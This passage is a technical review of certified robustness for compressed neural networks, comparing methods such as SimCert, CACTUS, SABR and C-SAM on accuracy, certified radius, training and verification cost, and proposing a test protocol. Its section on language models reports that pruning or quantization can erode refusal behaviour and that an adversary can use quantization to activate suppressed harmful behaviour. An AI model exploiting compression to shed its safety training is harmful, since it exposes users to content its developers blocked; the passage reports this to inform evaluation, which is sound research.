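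To calculate the probability that the outputs stay close, SimCert bounds their difference from above and below by linear functions of the input. It then calculates the mean and variance of these functions and applies Bernstein's inequality, which limits the probability that a random quantity is far from its mean. An earlier method, PROVEN, used Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible values. Compression usually changes the output by similar amounts across a region, so the variance is small and including it gives a tighter bound.

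Li and colleagues illustrate this with an input x drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, a difference that lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and a tolerance of 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays within the tolerance at least 13.9% of the time, and Bernstein's guarantees 23.6%. Both are far too cautious here, since the same two lines guarantee 77.8% when the probability is calculated exactly. The upper line never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than about −0.56. An exact calculation is harder with thousands of input coordinates.

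The largest network in the experiments has five fully connected layers of 2,048 neurons and about 23 million weights. It classifies CIFAR-10 images in which 30 randomly chosen pixels may change. The table gives the largest radius at which each method could guarantee similar outputs.

| Pruned | Tolerance | NeuroDiff, every input | PROVEN, 99.99% of inputs | SimCert, 99.99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
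| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

The radius grows again at 15% pruning because Li and colleagues also allowed a larger difference there. SimCert's radius is between 9% and 20% larger than NeuroDiff's, a modest gain given that SimCert gives up the guarantee on every input. SimCert was tested only up to 15% pruning, whereas CACTUS was tested at 50% and more. SimCert bounds the change in the outputs, so a claim about the predicted class still needs a sufficient margin.

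For random inputs, a simpler alternative is to test a sample. If about 30,000 random inputs from the region produce no difference above the tolerance, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the difference stays within the tolerance at least 99.99% of the time. SimCert's bound doesn't depend on which inputs are drawn, but sampling works at any compression level and can test the actual program on the actual device, including all its rounding.

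## What it costs in accuracy, radius and computing time

Training a network for compression takes longer than ordinary certified training, and it may lower accuracy even if the network is never compressed. Compression can then shrink the region that a certificate covers. The device running the compressed network should need less memory and less time per input, but some kinds of compression save only one of these, or neither.

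### Accuracy before compression

CACTUS trains one set of weights for use in several networks, so the uncompressed network will probably lose some accuracy. The table gives standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with every weight kept at full precision.

| Network | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SABR, run by Xu and Singh | 79.21 / 62.83 | 52.38 / 35.13 |
| CACTUS, trained for pruning | 78.29 / 61.90 | 51.97 / 34.76 |
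| CACTUS, trained for quantization | 75.78 / 60.73 | 51.27 / 32.65 |
| CACTUS, trained for both | – | 50.11 / 31.87 |
| SABR, tuned by Mao and colleagues | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP, tuned by Mao and colleagues | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| SABR, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96 / 64.11 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

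Training for pruning lowers both standard and certified accuracy by about 0.9 points at 2/255 and 0.4 points at 8/255. The 0.4-point loss could be due to chance, since the deviations that Xu and Singh report imply a standard error of 0.6 to 0.7 points. Training for quantization lowers standard accuracy by 3.4 points and certified accuracy by 2.1 points at 2/255. At 8/255, the losses are 1.1 and 2.5 points, respectively. Training for both pruning and quantization lowers certified accuracy by 3.3 points at 8/255. On MNIST, no loss exceeds 0.6 points.

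Making a network certifiable lowers accuracy far more. With ordinary training, Mao and colleagues got 91.27% standard accuracy from the same seven-layer design, CNN7. Training with SABR instead lowers this by 12 points at a radius of 2/255 and by 39 points at 8/255.

CACTUS trails the best current networks by more than it trails Xu and Singh's own SABR network. At 2/255, CACTUS trained for pruning is 3.7 points lower in standard accuracy and 2.2 points lower in certified accuracy than the SABR network that Kaulen and colleagues tuned. Xu and Singh's SABR network is itself 2.8 and 1.3 points below the tuned one, so most of the gap comes from the baseline. The tuned figures are somewhat generous because both benchmark groups tuned on the test images. CACTUS can be used with any certified loss, so better tuning should help it too, though nobody seems to have checked whether the gain remains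 after pruning.

The newest training methods add a teacher network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* trains the teacher against attacks, then trains a second network to match the teacher's output probabilities even on adversarial inputs, while also minimising the IBP loss. It reports the best certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks on several benchmarks. The teacher adds only one forward pass per batch, but it must be trained first. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also uses distillation, and reports that its gains require noticeably more training or verification time.

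That paper leaves CIFAR-10 at 8/255 out of its comparison because Lipschitz-based methods get the best results at that radius. These methods use networks built to limit how fast the outputs can change with the input, so a certificate follows directly from the margin. They are worth considering for a developer who needs the larger radius, before preparing a ReLU network for compression.

### Certified radius

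Certified accuracy at a single ε is a poor measure of how much each input's certified radius shrinks. Let Rᵢ be the certified radius of test input i, or zero if the network misclassifies it. Certified accuracy at ε is then the share of inputs with Rᵢ ≥ ε, and the average radius is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε.

Xu and Singh report each network's certified accuracy at only one radius. They trained separate networks for 2/255 and 8/255, so the 62.83% and 35.13% for SABR don't show how one network's accuracy changes with radius, and the change in radius at any given input is unknown.

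To measure it, a developer would search for the largest certifiable ε at each input, before and after compression:

1. Fix the verifier, the time limit and the tolerance, and use the same ones for both networks.
2. For each correctly classified input, attack the network to find a radius at which it fails. The certified radius lies between zero and that value.
3. Narrow that range by binary search with the verifier until it is smaller than the tolerance.
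4. Compare the two radii input by input, and report how many inputs lost more than a stated share as well as the average.

Narrowing the radius from a range of 16/255 to a sixteenth of a brightness step takes eight verifier runs for each input on each network. Timeouts can only make the measured radius too low.

The two-neuron network's certified radius can be calculated without a search. At the input (1, 1), IBP's bound on the margin is m − kε, where m is the margin at that input and k is the sum of the absolute weights, so the certified radius is m/k.

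| Version | m | k | IBP radius | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.43 | – |
| −0.2 removed | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.37 | −14% |
| −0.2 and 0.3 removed | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.25 | −42% |
| Original rounded to multiples of 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | +17% |

Testing these networks at a single ε could support very different conclusions, depending on the ε chosen. At 0.2, IBP certifies all four versions, so compression seems harmless. At 0.3, IBP no longer certifies the version produced by the second removal. At 0.45, it certifies only the rounded version, so compression seems to help.

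The radius also depends on the verifier. CROWN certifies the network with two weights removed at every ε below 1, so the fall to 0.25 is only in what IBP can prove. The same problem arises in full-sized networks. On their SABR network, Mao and colleagues certified 12.12% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 with IBP and 63.61% with MN-BaB. For a network trained with IBP, the figures were 54.22% and 55.99%. Radii measured with IBP would therefore be of very little use for judging a network trained with SABR or CACTUS.

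Training at a larger ε than the specification requires might leave some radius to spare for compression. Mao and colleagues got their best SABR network for 2/255 by training at 3/255. Kaulen and colleagues found that the training radius strongly affects the balance between standard and certified accuracy, but neither group compressed its networks.

### Training time

Xu and Singh give training times for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 on one A100 graphics card.

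| Training method | Minutes | Increase over SABR |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 296 | – |
| CACTUS for quantization | 365 | 23% |
| CACTUS, one pruned copy at a random sparsity | 416 | 41% |
| CACTUS, sparsity rising during training | 587 | 98% |
| CACTUS, three fixed sparsities | 623 | 110% |
| CACTUS, sparsities chosen from the weight magnitudes | 734 | 148% |
| CACTUS, five sparsities | 1,124 | 280% |

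The five-sparsity version took nearly 12 hours longer than the default and gained 0.05 points of certified accuracy at 70% sparsity. Larger sets did not help the uncompressed network either. As the set grew from two networks to seven, standard accuracy fell from 51.97% to 50.89%, while certified accuracy stayed within half a point.

The default increases training time by only 41%, even though the method computes SABR's loss on two networks. Mao and colleagues express training time in units of T, the time for one ordinary training step. An IBP step takes 2T. A SABR step takes (M + 2)T, where M is the number of attack steps, because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass. With ten attack steps, that is 12T. Repeating the whole step for the pruned copy would double this time, while reusing the full network's adversarial example would add only about 2T, or 17%. The measured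 increase is between the two, so the implementation may share some of the work.

For a single target size, VeriCompress is much faster than competing pruning methods. Kaur and colleagues trained a seven-layer network for the same total number of epochs with each method, which took 7,500 seconds with VeriCompress, 18,800 with FaShapley and 20,900 with HYDRA. They attribute the difference partly to ranking units by the size of their weights, which avoids a separate phase of training importance scores. The times appear to cover one run each and to exclude the repeated runs needed to tune how often VeriCompress switches units off.

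At the other extreme, NRSLoss takes 1,600 epochs to produce its best network at 2/255, compared with 100 for CACTUS. That network kept 21% of its convolutional weights, which takes seven rounds of pruning and eight trainings of 200 epochs each.

### Verification time

Certification usually takes longer than training. On the same graphics card, Mao and colleagues needed 6.7 hours to train their SABR network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 44 hours to certify it. At that rate, certifying the full network and two pruned versions from scratch would take about 130 hours, so the two hours that CACTUS adds to training are a small part of the total.

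A short time limit for verification is good enough for choosing between networks, and a longer limit can be saved for the final network. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,585 hours verifying their SABR networks at 2/255, or about 144 hours per network. A limit of 100 seconds reduced the total to 227 hours and left the ranking of the best settings largely unchanged.

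Verification time also depends on the training method. With the long limit, it averaged 52 seconds per image for SABR networks and 7 seconds for IBP networks. SABR's higher accuracy may still justify the extra time, but a developer who has to certify many compressed versions will spend that extra time on each one.

### Memory and speed on the device

Kaur and colleagues ran compressed and dense networks on a Google Pixel 6 phone.

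| Network | Storage | Peak working memory | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer, dense | 68.8 MB | 98 MB | 6.4 ms |
| Seven-layer, compressed | 13.7 MB | 60 MB | 3.5 ms |
| ResNet, dense | 16.9 MB | 50 MB | 4.54 ms |
| ResNet, compressed | 2.07 MB | 37 MB | 0.81 ms |

Both compressed networks are described as 90% smaller, but the figure for the seven-layer network doesn't match that reduction. At four bytes each, a tenth of its parameters would take up 6.4 MB and a fifth would take up 13.2 MB. The measured network therefore probably kept 20% of its parameters. The network pruned to that level had 7.2 points less standard accuracy and 2.1 points less certified accuracy than the dense network.

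The time per image fell much less than the size, probably because the convolutions do most of the computation. Based on the dimensions that Xu and Singh give, the large fully connected layer holds nearly all of CNN7's weights but performs only 11% of the multiplications. The convolutions perform the rest because they apply each weight at hundreds of positions in the image. Shrinking the large layer therefore saves mostly memory, and saving much time requires shrinking the convolutions.

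These savings depend on removing whole channels and neurons, as VeriCompress does. Unstructured pruning may bring no speed-up, because ordinary processors multiply whole blocks of a weight matrix at once, and multiplying by zero takes as long as any other multiplication. To skip the zeros, a program has to look up where the remaining weights are and fetch the matching inputs from scattered places in memory, which is often slower unless very few weights remain. Some chips can skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern, such as two in every group of four weights, but plain magnitude pruning doesn't produce such a pattern.

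Global pruning of CNN7 might save little computation, even on a chip that skips every multiplication by zero. If all the removed weights came from the large layer, 70% sparsity would save only 8% of the multiplications.

The memory saving can disappear as well, because the file has to record the position of each surviving weight. At 70% sparsity, CNN7 keeps 5.2 million weights. With four bytes for each weight and four for its position, they take up 41 MB, compared with 69 MB for the unpruned network. With 8-bit weights, the sparse file takes up 26 MB, more than the 17 MB needed to store every weight, zeros included. Using one bit per weight to mark whether it survives reduces the 8-bit file to about 7 MB, but the processor still has to unpack it.

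Quantizing 32-bit weights to 8 bits cuts their storage to a quarter and speeds up computation on chips with fast integer arithmetic. It doesn't require recording the positions of the remaining weights, as sparse storage of a pruned network does. Xu and Singh publish no memory or speed measurements for pruning or quantization.

### One adaptable network or several small ones

For devices with fixed memory, a small network trained separately for each is probably the better choice. The strongest evidence is Kaulen and colleagues' comparison of architectures at 2/255. Their five-layer network has about 4.3 million weights, a quarter as many as CNN7, and needs about 13% as many multiplications. One such network trained with MTL-IBP was among the best found, since no other network trained with that method, including wider and deeper ones, beat it on both standard and certified accuracy. The time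 limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured small networks, but a developer who has to certify every version would benefit from fast verification anyway.

Training time is a weak reason to choose the adaptable network. Three SABR runs at CNN7's full size would take 888 minutes, compared with 416 for CACTUS, and smaller networks would train faster. CACTUS therefore saves at most eight hours, which is small compared with the time needed to verify three networks with either approach.

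The adaptable network makes more sense when a single device has to switch between network sizes while running, since a magnitude threshold is enough to define each unstructured version. Storing separate networks with 100%, 50% and 30% of CNN7's weights would take 124 MB, compared with 69 MB for the shared set. If the device never needs the full-size network, storing the two smaller ones separately takes less space than the shared set, at 55 MB.

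Switching between separately trained networks also changes which inputs have certificates. Mao and colleagues counted the MNIST images that SABR-trained five-layer and seven-layer networks failed to certify at ε = 0.3. Their counts imply that the smaller network certified 97.3% of the images that the larger one certified. The difference may be much greater on harder data. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, six networks trained with different methods all certified 43% of the images and all failed to certify 24%, so certification of the remaining third depended on the network. Pruned versions of one CACTUS network may well agree more closely, but there are no retention rates to confirm this.

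## Testing on compression the training did not foresee

A developer who trains with CACTUS or QA-IBP plans for a particular kind of compression, but the network may later be compressed differently. A customer may prune more than planned, or a new chip may accept only 4-bit weights. No theorem guarantees that the benefit of training carries over, so someone has to compress the network in the new way and run the verifier again. Any resulting certificate is as valid as one for planned compression, but the developer can't know in advance how many inputs will be certified.

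The table orders such tests by their distance from the training conditions, and lists what Xu and Singh tried with CACTUS.

| What is new | Example | Published test of CACTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Level | More sparsity than in training | 90%, 95% and 99%, after training up to about 75% |
| Selection rule | Whole channels instead of single weights | Two new rules, at 50% and 70% |
| Kind of compression | Rounding after training for pruning | One test in each direction |
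| Combination | A network both pruned and rounded | None |
| Architecture or data | A residual network, more classes | ResNet-18 and TinyImageNet, with new training |

The main pruning experiments already tested new selection rules. The gains over SABR were large in some settings and no larger than chance could produce in others.

### Sparsities above the training range

The figures below are standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

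| Sparsity | SABR, 8/255 | CACTUS, 8/255 | SABR, 2/255 | CACTUS, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.38 / 35.13 | 51.97 / 34.76 | 79.21 / 62.83 | 78.29 / 61.90 |
| 90% | 32.45 / 18.67 | 38.21 / 22.34 | 45.32 / 32.45 | 48.67 / 35.23 |
| 95% | 25.67 / 12.89 | 31.45 / 16.78 | 38.45 / 26.78 | 42.34 / 29.56 |
| 99% | 15.23 / 5.67 | 19.87 / 8.45 | 24.56 / 15.67 | 28.34 / 18.45 |

CACTUS stays 3 to 4 points of certified accuracy ahead of SABR, but both fall steeply as sparsity increases. At 8/255, the CACTUS network keeps about two thirds of its certified accuracy at 90% sparsity and a quarter at 99%. Its certified accuracy at 99% sparsity is 8.45%, lower than the 10% a network would get by giving every image the same label.

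Retraining for the target sparsity seems to work much better. At 2/255 and 99% sparsity, HYDRA's larger CROWN-IBP network had 39.4% certified accuracy, more than twice the CACTUS figure, and even magnitude pruning with certified fine-tuning reached 34.6%. The architectures and losses differ, but HYDRA used a weaker verifier, which if anything lowered its figures.

Sparsity is also a poor measure of how far a test departs from training. Xu and Singh don't say which pruning rule they used here, and the rule matters a great deal in CNN7. Global pruning could reach 95% sparsity by removing weights only from the large fully connected layer, but to reach 99% it has to remove convolutional weights too.

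### From pruning to rounding and back

For a harder test, Xu and Singh quantized the network trained for pruning and pruned the one trained for quantization. They also trained a third network for both kinds of compression, using a pruned copy and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the SABR figures come from their main experiments.

| Training | Uncompressed | 70% pruned | int8 |
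|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 49.96 / 31.73 | 42.18 / 1.12 |
| CACTUS for pruning | 51.97 / 34.76 | 51.94 / 32.46 | 38.16 / 21.64 |
| CACTUS for quantization | 51.27 / 32.65 | 45.62 / 27.94 | 49.16 / 28.81 |
| CACTUS for both | 50.11 / 31.87 | 48.63 / 31.20 | 42.62 / 27.51 |

Training for quantization did not help with pruning. After 70% pruning, the network trained for quantization had 27.94% certified accuracy, nearly 4 points less than the SABR network, which was not trained for compression. Xu and Singh print two different figures for SABR in this setting, and 27.94% is below both, the lower of which is 28.89%.

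The reverse test, in which a pruning-trained network is quantized to int8, is harder to interpret. The network fell to 21.64%, 7 points below the network trained for quantization but 20 points above SABR, although its standard accuracy was 4 points lower than SABR's. SABR's drop to 1.12% has no good explanation, so the 20-point lead may be due more to a fault in the int8 conversion than to any benefit from training on pruned copies.

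Joint training is the safer choice if the developer doesn't know which kind of compression to expect. Its certified accuracy was 1.3 points below the better specialist's in both cases, a difference that could be due to chance. Its standard accuracy under int8 was further behind, at 42.62% compared with 49.16%.

### C-SAM and noise in the pruning mask

The quantization-trained network did poorly under pruning, which fits an argument that He and Chen (2026) make about a related method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*. SAM steers training toward weights around which the loss is flat, so that small changes to them do little harm. Pruning removes some connections completely and leaves the others as they were, so He and Chen argue that flatness under small changes does not imply tolerance to removed connections.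 Applying SAM after pruning has a different weakness, because a rule that does not account for robustness has already determined which connections remain.

Distance in weight space can't be the whole explanation. AWP's radius of 0.25 is so large that the pruned network may well lie within it, but a short gradient search is unlikely to come near that network.

He and Chen's method, C-SAM, perturbs the pruning mask instead of the weights. It gives each weight, or each channel in structured pruning, a soft mask value between 0 and 1 and proceeds as follows:

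1. Train the full network with the ordinary loss on the original images plus altered copies, such as faces with an added smile.
2. Freeze the weights. Set each mask value in proportion to the weight's magnitude, capped at 1, so that the largest 30% in each layer start at 1.
3. For each batch, make several noisy copies of the mask by adding random values between −0.5 and 0.5 and clipping the results to the range from 0 to 1. Update the mask using the four losses below.
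4. Keep the units with the highest mask values in each layer, delete the others, and fine-tune the surviving weights with the ordinary loss.

Write p_m(x) for the class probabilities under a noisy mask m. The losses are:

- **Stability:** ‖p_m(x) − p_n(x)‖², the squared difference between the outputs under two noisy masks m and n.
- **Ratio:** softplus(Z/d − 1), where Z is the largest change in any class's probability when the altered image replaces the original, and d is half the gap between the two highest probabilities. Softplus, ln(1 + eᵗ), is a smooth version of max(0, t).
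- **Consistency:** the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs under a noisy soft mask and under the final mask of zeros and ones.
- **Sparsity:** the sum of the mask values.

He and Chen weight them 5, 1, 1 and 0.0001. The ratio loss takes the margin test used for inherited certificates and applies it to probabilities. If no probability moves by as much as d, the predicted class can't change.

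"Certified robustness" has a much weaker meaning here than in the work on SABR or CACTUS. Each dataset has one kind of change: a smile added to faces in CelebA-HQ, a sunrise glow behind the flowers in Flowers-102, and fog over CIFAR-10 photographs. An image counts as certified if the network classifies it correctly with probability at least 99.9% when the strength of the change is random, on a scale from 0 to 1. He and Chen estimate a bound on the failure probability from ten batches of 100 altered images. By their formula, the bound for each image has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low. The formula assumes one fixed setting of the bound's free parameter, but they appear to choose the best of about 500 settings on the same samples, so the true risk may be higher.

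Such a certificate does not protect against pixel changes that an attacker chooses. *ProCerDCL* (2026) shows the same limitation in a similar guarantee about random changes. On networks with simulated 8-bit arithmetic, the certified radii were larger than the change an attack needed, with fitted slopes of 3.8 to 6.5.

The table gives standard accuracy and this probabilistic certified accuracy for ResNet-18 trained with the larger of two sets of altered images. S²-SAM fine-tunes a magnitude-pruned network with a version of SAM.

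| Network | Faces, smile | Flowers, glow | CIFAR-10, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, ordinary training | 83.79 / 71 | 96.70 / 81 | 93.32 / 86 |
| Magnitude pruning, 50% | 81.98 / 66 | 87.90 / 55 | 86.63 / 56 |
| HYDRA, 50% | 51.19 / 48 | 77.87 / 64 | 86.43 / 64 |
| S²-SAM, 50% | 75.06 / 55 | 87.41 / 76 | 79.42 / 21 |
| C-SAM, 50% | 79.09 / 74 | 96.33 / 91 | 92.70 / 82 |
| Magnitude pruning, 70% | 67.90 / 46 | 69.93 / 36 | 84.64 / 46 |
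| C-SAM, 70% | 76.46 / 63 | 96.70 / 90 | 91.77 / 67 |

C-SAM has the highest certified figure among the pruned networks throughout. Each figure comes from 100 test images, so its 3-point lead over the unpruned network on faces amounts to three images. He and Chen also report a 42-point improvement for GoogLeNet on faces, where C-SAM certified 49% and magnitude pruning 7%. Magnitude pruning had reduced that network's standard accuracy to 44%, compared with 71% for C-SAM, so much of the gap comes from the difference in standard accuracy. HYDRA was used here with an adversarial loss against pixel changes, so its results don't show how it would perform with a certified loss.

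Removing the stability loss lowered the certified figure on faces from 74% to 68%, and removing the ratio loss lowered it to 66%. So the mask noise seems to help, though by only a few images. He and Chen trained a separate mask for each sparsity and did not test any mask at another sparsity or after rounding, so it is unclear whether mask noise prepares a network for unforeseen pruning. An obvious next experiment is to add the same noise to SABR's loss and verify the results in the usual way.

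### Networks both pruned and rounded

Developers often combine pruning with quantization to save more memory. Xu and Singh tested their jointly trained network under pruning and quantization separately, but they report no results for a network that was both pruned and quantized to int8.

Two changes that each preserve a certificate can break it when combined. In the two-neuron network at (1, 1), with ε = 0.3, IBP's margin is 0.27. Removing the weight −0.2 lowers the margin to 0.13. Rounding all four weights to multiples of 0.23 instead gives 0.92, 0.23, 0.69 and −0.23, with a margin of 0.07. IBP still certifies the network after either change. Removing the weight −0.2 and rounding the other three gives a margin of 0.805 − 0.897 = −0.09, so IBP no longer certifies the network.

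The number format can also undo part of the pruning. Some formats shift their levels to fit the range of the weights. If zero is not one of those levels, every removed weight becomes a small non-zero number.

### New architectures and data

Xu and Singh trained new networks for their tests on ResNet-18 and TinyImageNet, so the results show whether the training method works with that architecture and dataset, but not how a single network performs on data outside its training set. The table gives the pruning results.

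| Dataset, ε | Sparsity | SABR | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% | 45.32 / 28.76 | 48.65 / 31.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70% | 42.18 / 25.63 | 46.89 / 29.87 |
| TinyImageNet, 4/255 | None | 32.45 / 18.67 | 31.78 / 18.23 |
| TinyImageNet, 4/255 | 50% | 28.67 / 15.34 | 31.23 / 17.45 |
| TinyImageNet, 4/255 | 70% | 25.45 / 12.78 | 28.67 / 15.23 |

CACTUS is slightly behind on the unpruned TinyImageNet network and 2 to 4 points ahead in certified accuracy on every pruned one. At 70% sparsity on TinyImageNet it keeps 84% of its certified accuracy, and SABR keeps 68%. (The 68% is uncertain, because SABR's unpruned pair is one of the duplicated entries.)

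Complete verification was too slow for these networks, so Xu and Singh used α-CROWN, which does not split unstable neurons. As a result, all the certified figures may be several points too low. The comparison between the training methods may also be off, because a verifier that doesn't split does relatively well on networks with few unstable neurons, and one method may produce fewer of them than the other. Xu and Singh report no standard deviations for these tests.

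### Second-order pruning, 4-bit formats and low-rank factorization

Xu and Singh acknowledge that they tested only magnitude pruning and uniform quantization. No published work seems to test certified training under three other common compression schemes, which all change the weights in ways that CACTUS's training does not simulate.

Second-order pruning uses the curvature of the loss to decide which weights to remove, and methods such as SparseGPT also adjust the remaining weights to compensate. The result is no longer a masked copy of the trained network, so it may be quite different from the pruned copies used in training. The adjustment usually preserves ordinary outputs better than magnitude pruning does, but it is not optimized for the worst case around each input.

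Four-bit rounding with evenly spaced levels can move a weight 17 times as far as 8-bit rounding. Popular formats for language models, such as NF4, space their levels unevenly, so the widest gap between levels determines the largest error. Yang and colleagues used randomized smoothing to certify networks at about 3 and 4 bits, but work on training such low-bit networks with interval bounds is missing.

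Low-rank factorization replaces an n × n weight matrix with a product USVᵀ, where U and V have only r columns and S is r × r. For n = 512 and r = 32, this reduces 262,144 weights to 33,792 and changes nearly every entry of the original matrix. The factored form can loosen interval bounds, because a verifier that passes boxes through the three factors in turn takes absolute values three times instead of once. Multiplying the factors first avoids this, as long as the verifier allows for the different rounding on the device.

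*Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trains such networks to resist attacks by controlling the condition number of S (the ratio of its largest to smallest singular value). This may be a good starting point for certified training, but resisting attacks does not prove that a network is robust.

### Larger networks and language models

*LipNeXt* (2026) extends certified training to ImageNet and to models with a billion parameters, much larger than CNN7, using layers with a known limit on how far they can stretch a difference between two inputs. Compression can break that limit. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2, preserves every length, but pruning its last entry to zero lets it stretch some differences by 14%. If the margin stays the same, one such layer shrinks the certified radius by about 13%,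 and the effect can multiply over many layers. The limits therefore need recomputing after any pruning or rounding.

The guarantees available for language models are of a different kind. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, certify sets of changes to the output layer that do not change the model's predictions. They choose which weights may change, bound how far those changes can move each token's score, and apply a margin test. To pass, the largest possible shifts in the scores of the winning token and a rival must add up to less than the winning token's lead.

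On OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about seven billion weights, this method selected 27,550 weights whose signs may flip in any combination or which pruning may remove. Eamaz and Soltanalian then tested the selection on 8,192 new passages. Some permitted edit could change a prediction on 4 passages under one setting for compressing the model's working memory and on 6 under another, which puts the true rates below 0.22% and 0.26% with high confidence. These guarantees cover passages drawn from the same source, not prompts written by an attacker, and they apply to edits of only a tiny fraction of the model's weights.

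In one comparison, 86.0% of the single-weight edits considered left the outputs almost unchanged after quantization-aware training, compared with 3.2% for a model rounded only after training. Training with rounding may therefore protect ordinary predictions against other weight changes as well as rounding.

Lamaakal and colleagues applied T3C, which combines low-rank factorization with quantization, to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. T3C's "certificate" is an estimate of how far the outputs drift on calibration text, not a proof of robustness. The estimate also does not track compression reliably in this test, since it is 0.26 for the smallest version and 0.27 for the largest. The smallest version also predicts text best, although they say that a larger budget never lowers accuracy.

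Most work on compressed language models measures safety without certifying anything. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. These included 11 models compressed to 4 bits with one of two widely used methods, GPTQ or AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization, which is unrelated to AWP). Seven of the 11 kept their measured text quality, but their refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A developer who checked only quality would have approved these seven. With the milder Q5_K_M format, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in all six models.

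The damage also depends on the kind of compression:

- In a model that handles images and text, *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that refusal behaviour dropped sharply between 30% and 50% sparsity, while 4-bit rounding preserved it better.
- *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that pruning only 10% to 20% of the weights destabilised the safety training of small language models, with thresholds that varied from model to model.
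- *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that low-rank factorization tended to improve resistance to attacks but weakened ethical and fair behaviour.

One good result under one scheme is thus weak evidence about another scheme or another property.

Some researchers have begun to account for compression in advance. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that 6% to 21% of previously unbiased answers became biased at 3 bits, and proposed simulating rounding noise during safety training, as quantization-aware training does to preserve accuracy. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) adds a penalty for bias to second-order pruning. In three model families, models pruned this way gave fewer unsafe responses than models pruned with ordinary SparseGPT. These results are averages over fixed sets of prompts.

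No average-case test covers compression chosen by an adversary. An adversary can exploit the fact that quantization can activate harmful behaviour the full-precision model suppresses, a finding Kadadekar credits to Egashira and colleagues.

### A test protocol

A convincing test of transfer must keep some compression schemes out of training, just as ordinary testing keeps out some images. The split below is an example for a network trained for pruning.

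| What is new | Used in training | Used for tuning | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 25% to 70% | 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Selection rule | Global magnitude | Magnitude within each layer | Whole channels; a second-order rule |
| Kind of compression | Pruning | – | 8-bit and 4-bit integers; low-rank factors |
| Combination | – | – | 50% pruned, then 8-bit |

1. **Fix the split before training.** Compress with the held-out schemes only after choosing every setting, and report each one separately. An average could hide the collapse of one version.

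2. **Include a baseline that was retrained for each scheme.** Take a SABR network, compress it with the held-out scheme, recompute the batch normalisation statistics and fine-tune it with the SABR loss. Also test the same network without fine-tuning. If the unprepared network certifies 30% of images, the prepared one 36% and the fine-tuned one 42%, preparation has recovered half of what retraining would. Give the fine-tuned baseline the same total training time as the prepared network.

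3. **Train several networks with different random seeds.** Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.06 points, but their certified accuracies at one radius had a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Those networks had ordinary training. For certified training, Xu and Singh report deviations of about 1.1 points, and at that level it takes about ten runs of each method before a one-point gain equals two standard errors. Choosing the best seed is no substitute. On a set of Mars photographs, Le and Cao found only a weak correlation between a network's results on one half of the test images and on the other.

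4. **Use the same images, verifier and time limit throughout, and report the retention rate for each held-out scheme.** Recording each input's margin before compression may help to explain the losses. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Hua and colleagues found that uncertain answers from language models were 3 to 11 times as likely to change under quantization as confident ones.

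5. **Verify the arithmetic that the device performs.** *ProCerDCL* offers a partial model for this step. It repeated its probabilistic tests with programs compiled separately for two generations of graphics card, and with the compiler TensorRT it got identical radii on all 200 inputs. Its 8-bit rounding was simulated, however, so the results don't cover an integer-only chip.

Verification takes the most computing time. At the speed Mao and colleagues report, verifying a thousand CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 takes about four and a half hours per network. Testing three methods with five seeds each on the eight held-out versions in the split above means verifying 120 networks, which takes roughly 530 hours on one graphics card. A developer without that much computing time can first reduce the number of images, since 300 are enough to detect a drop as large as the ones CACTUS showed at 90% sparsity.
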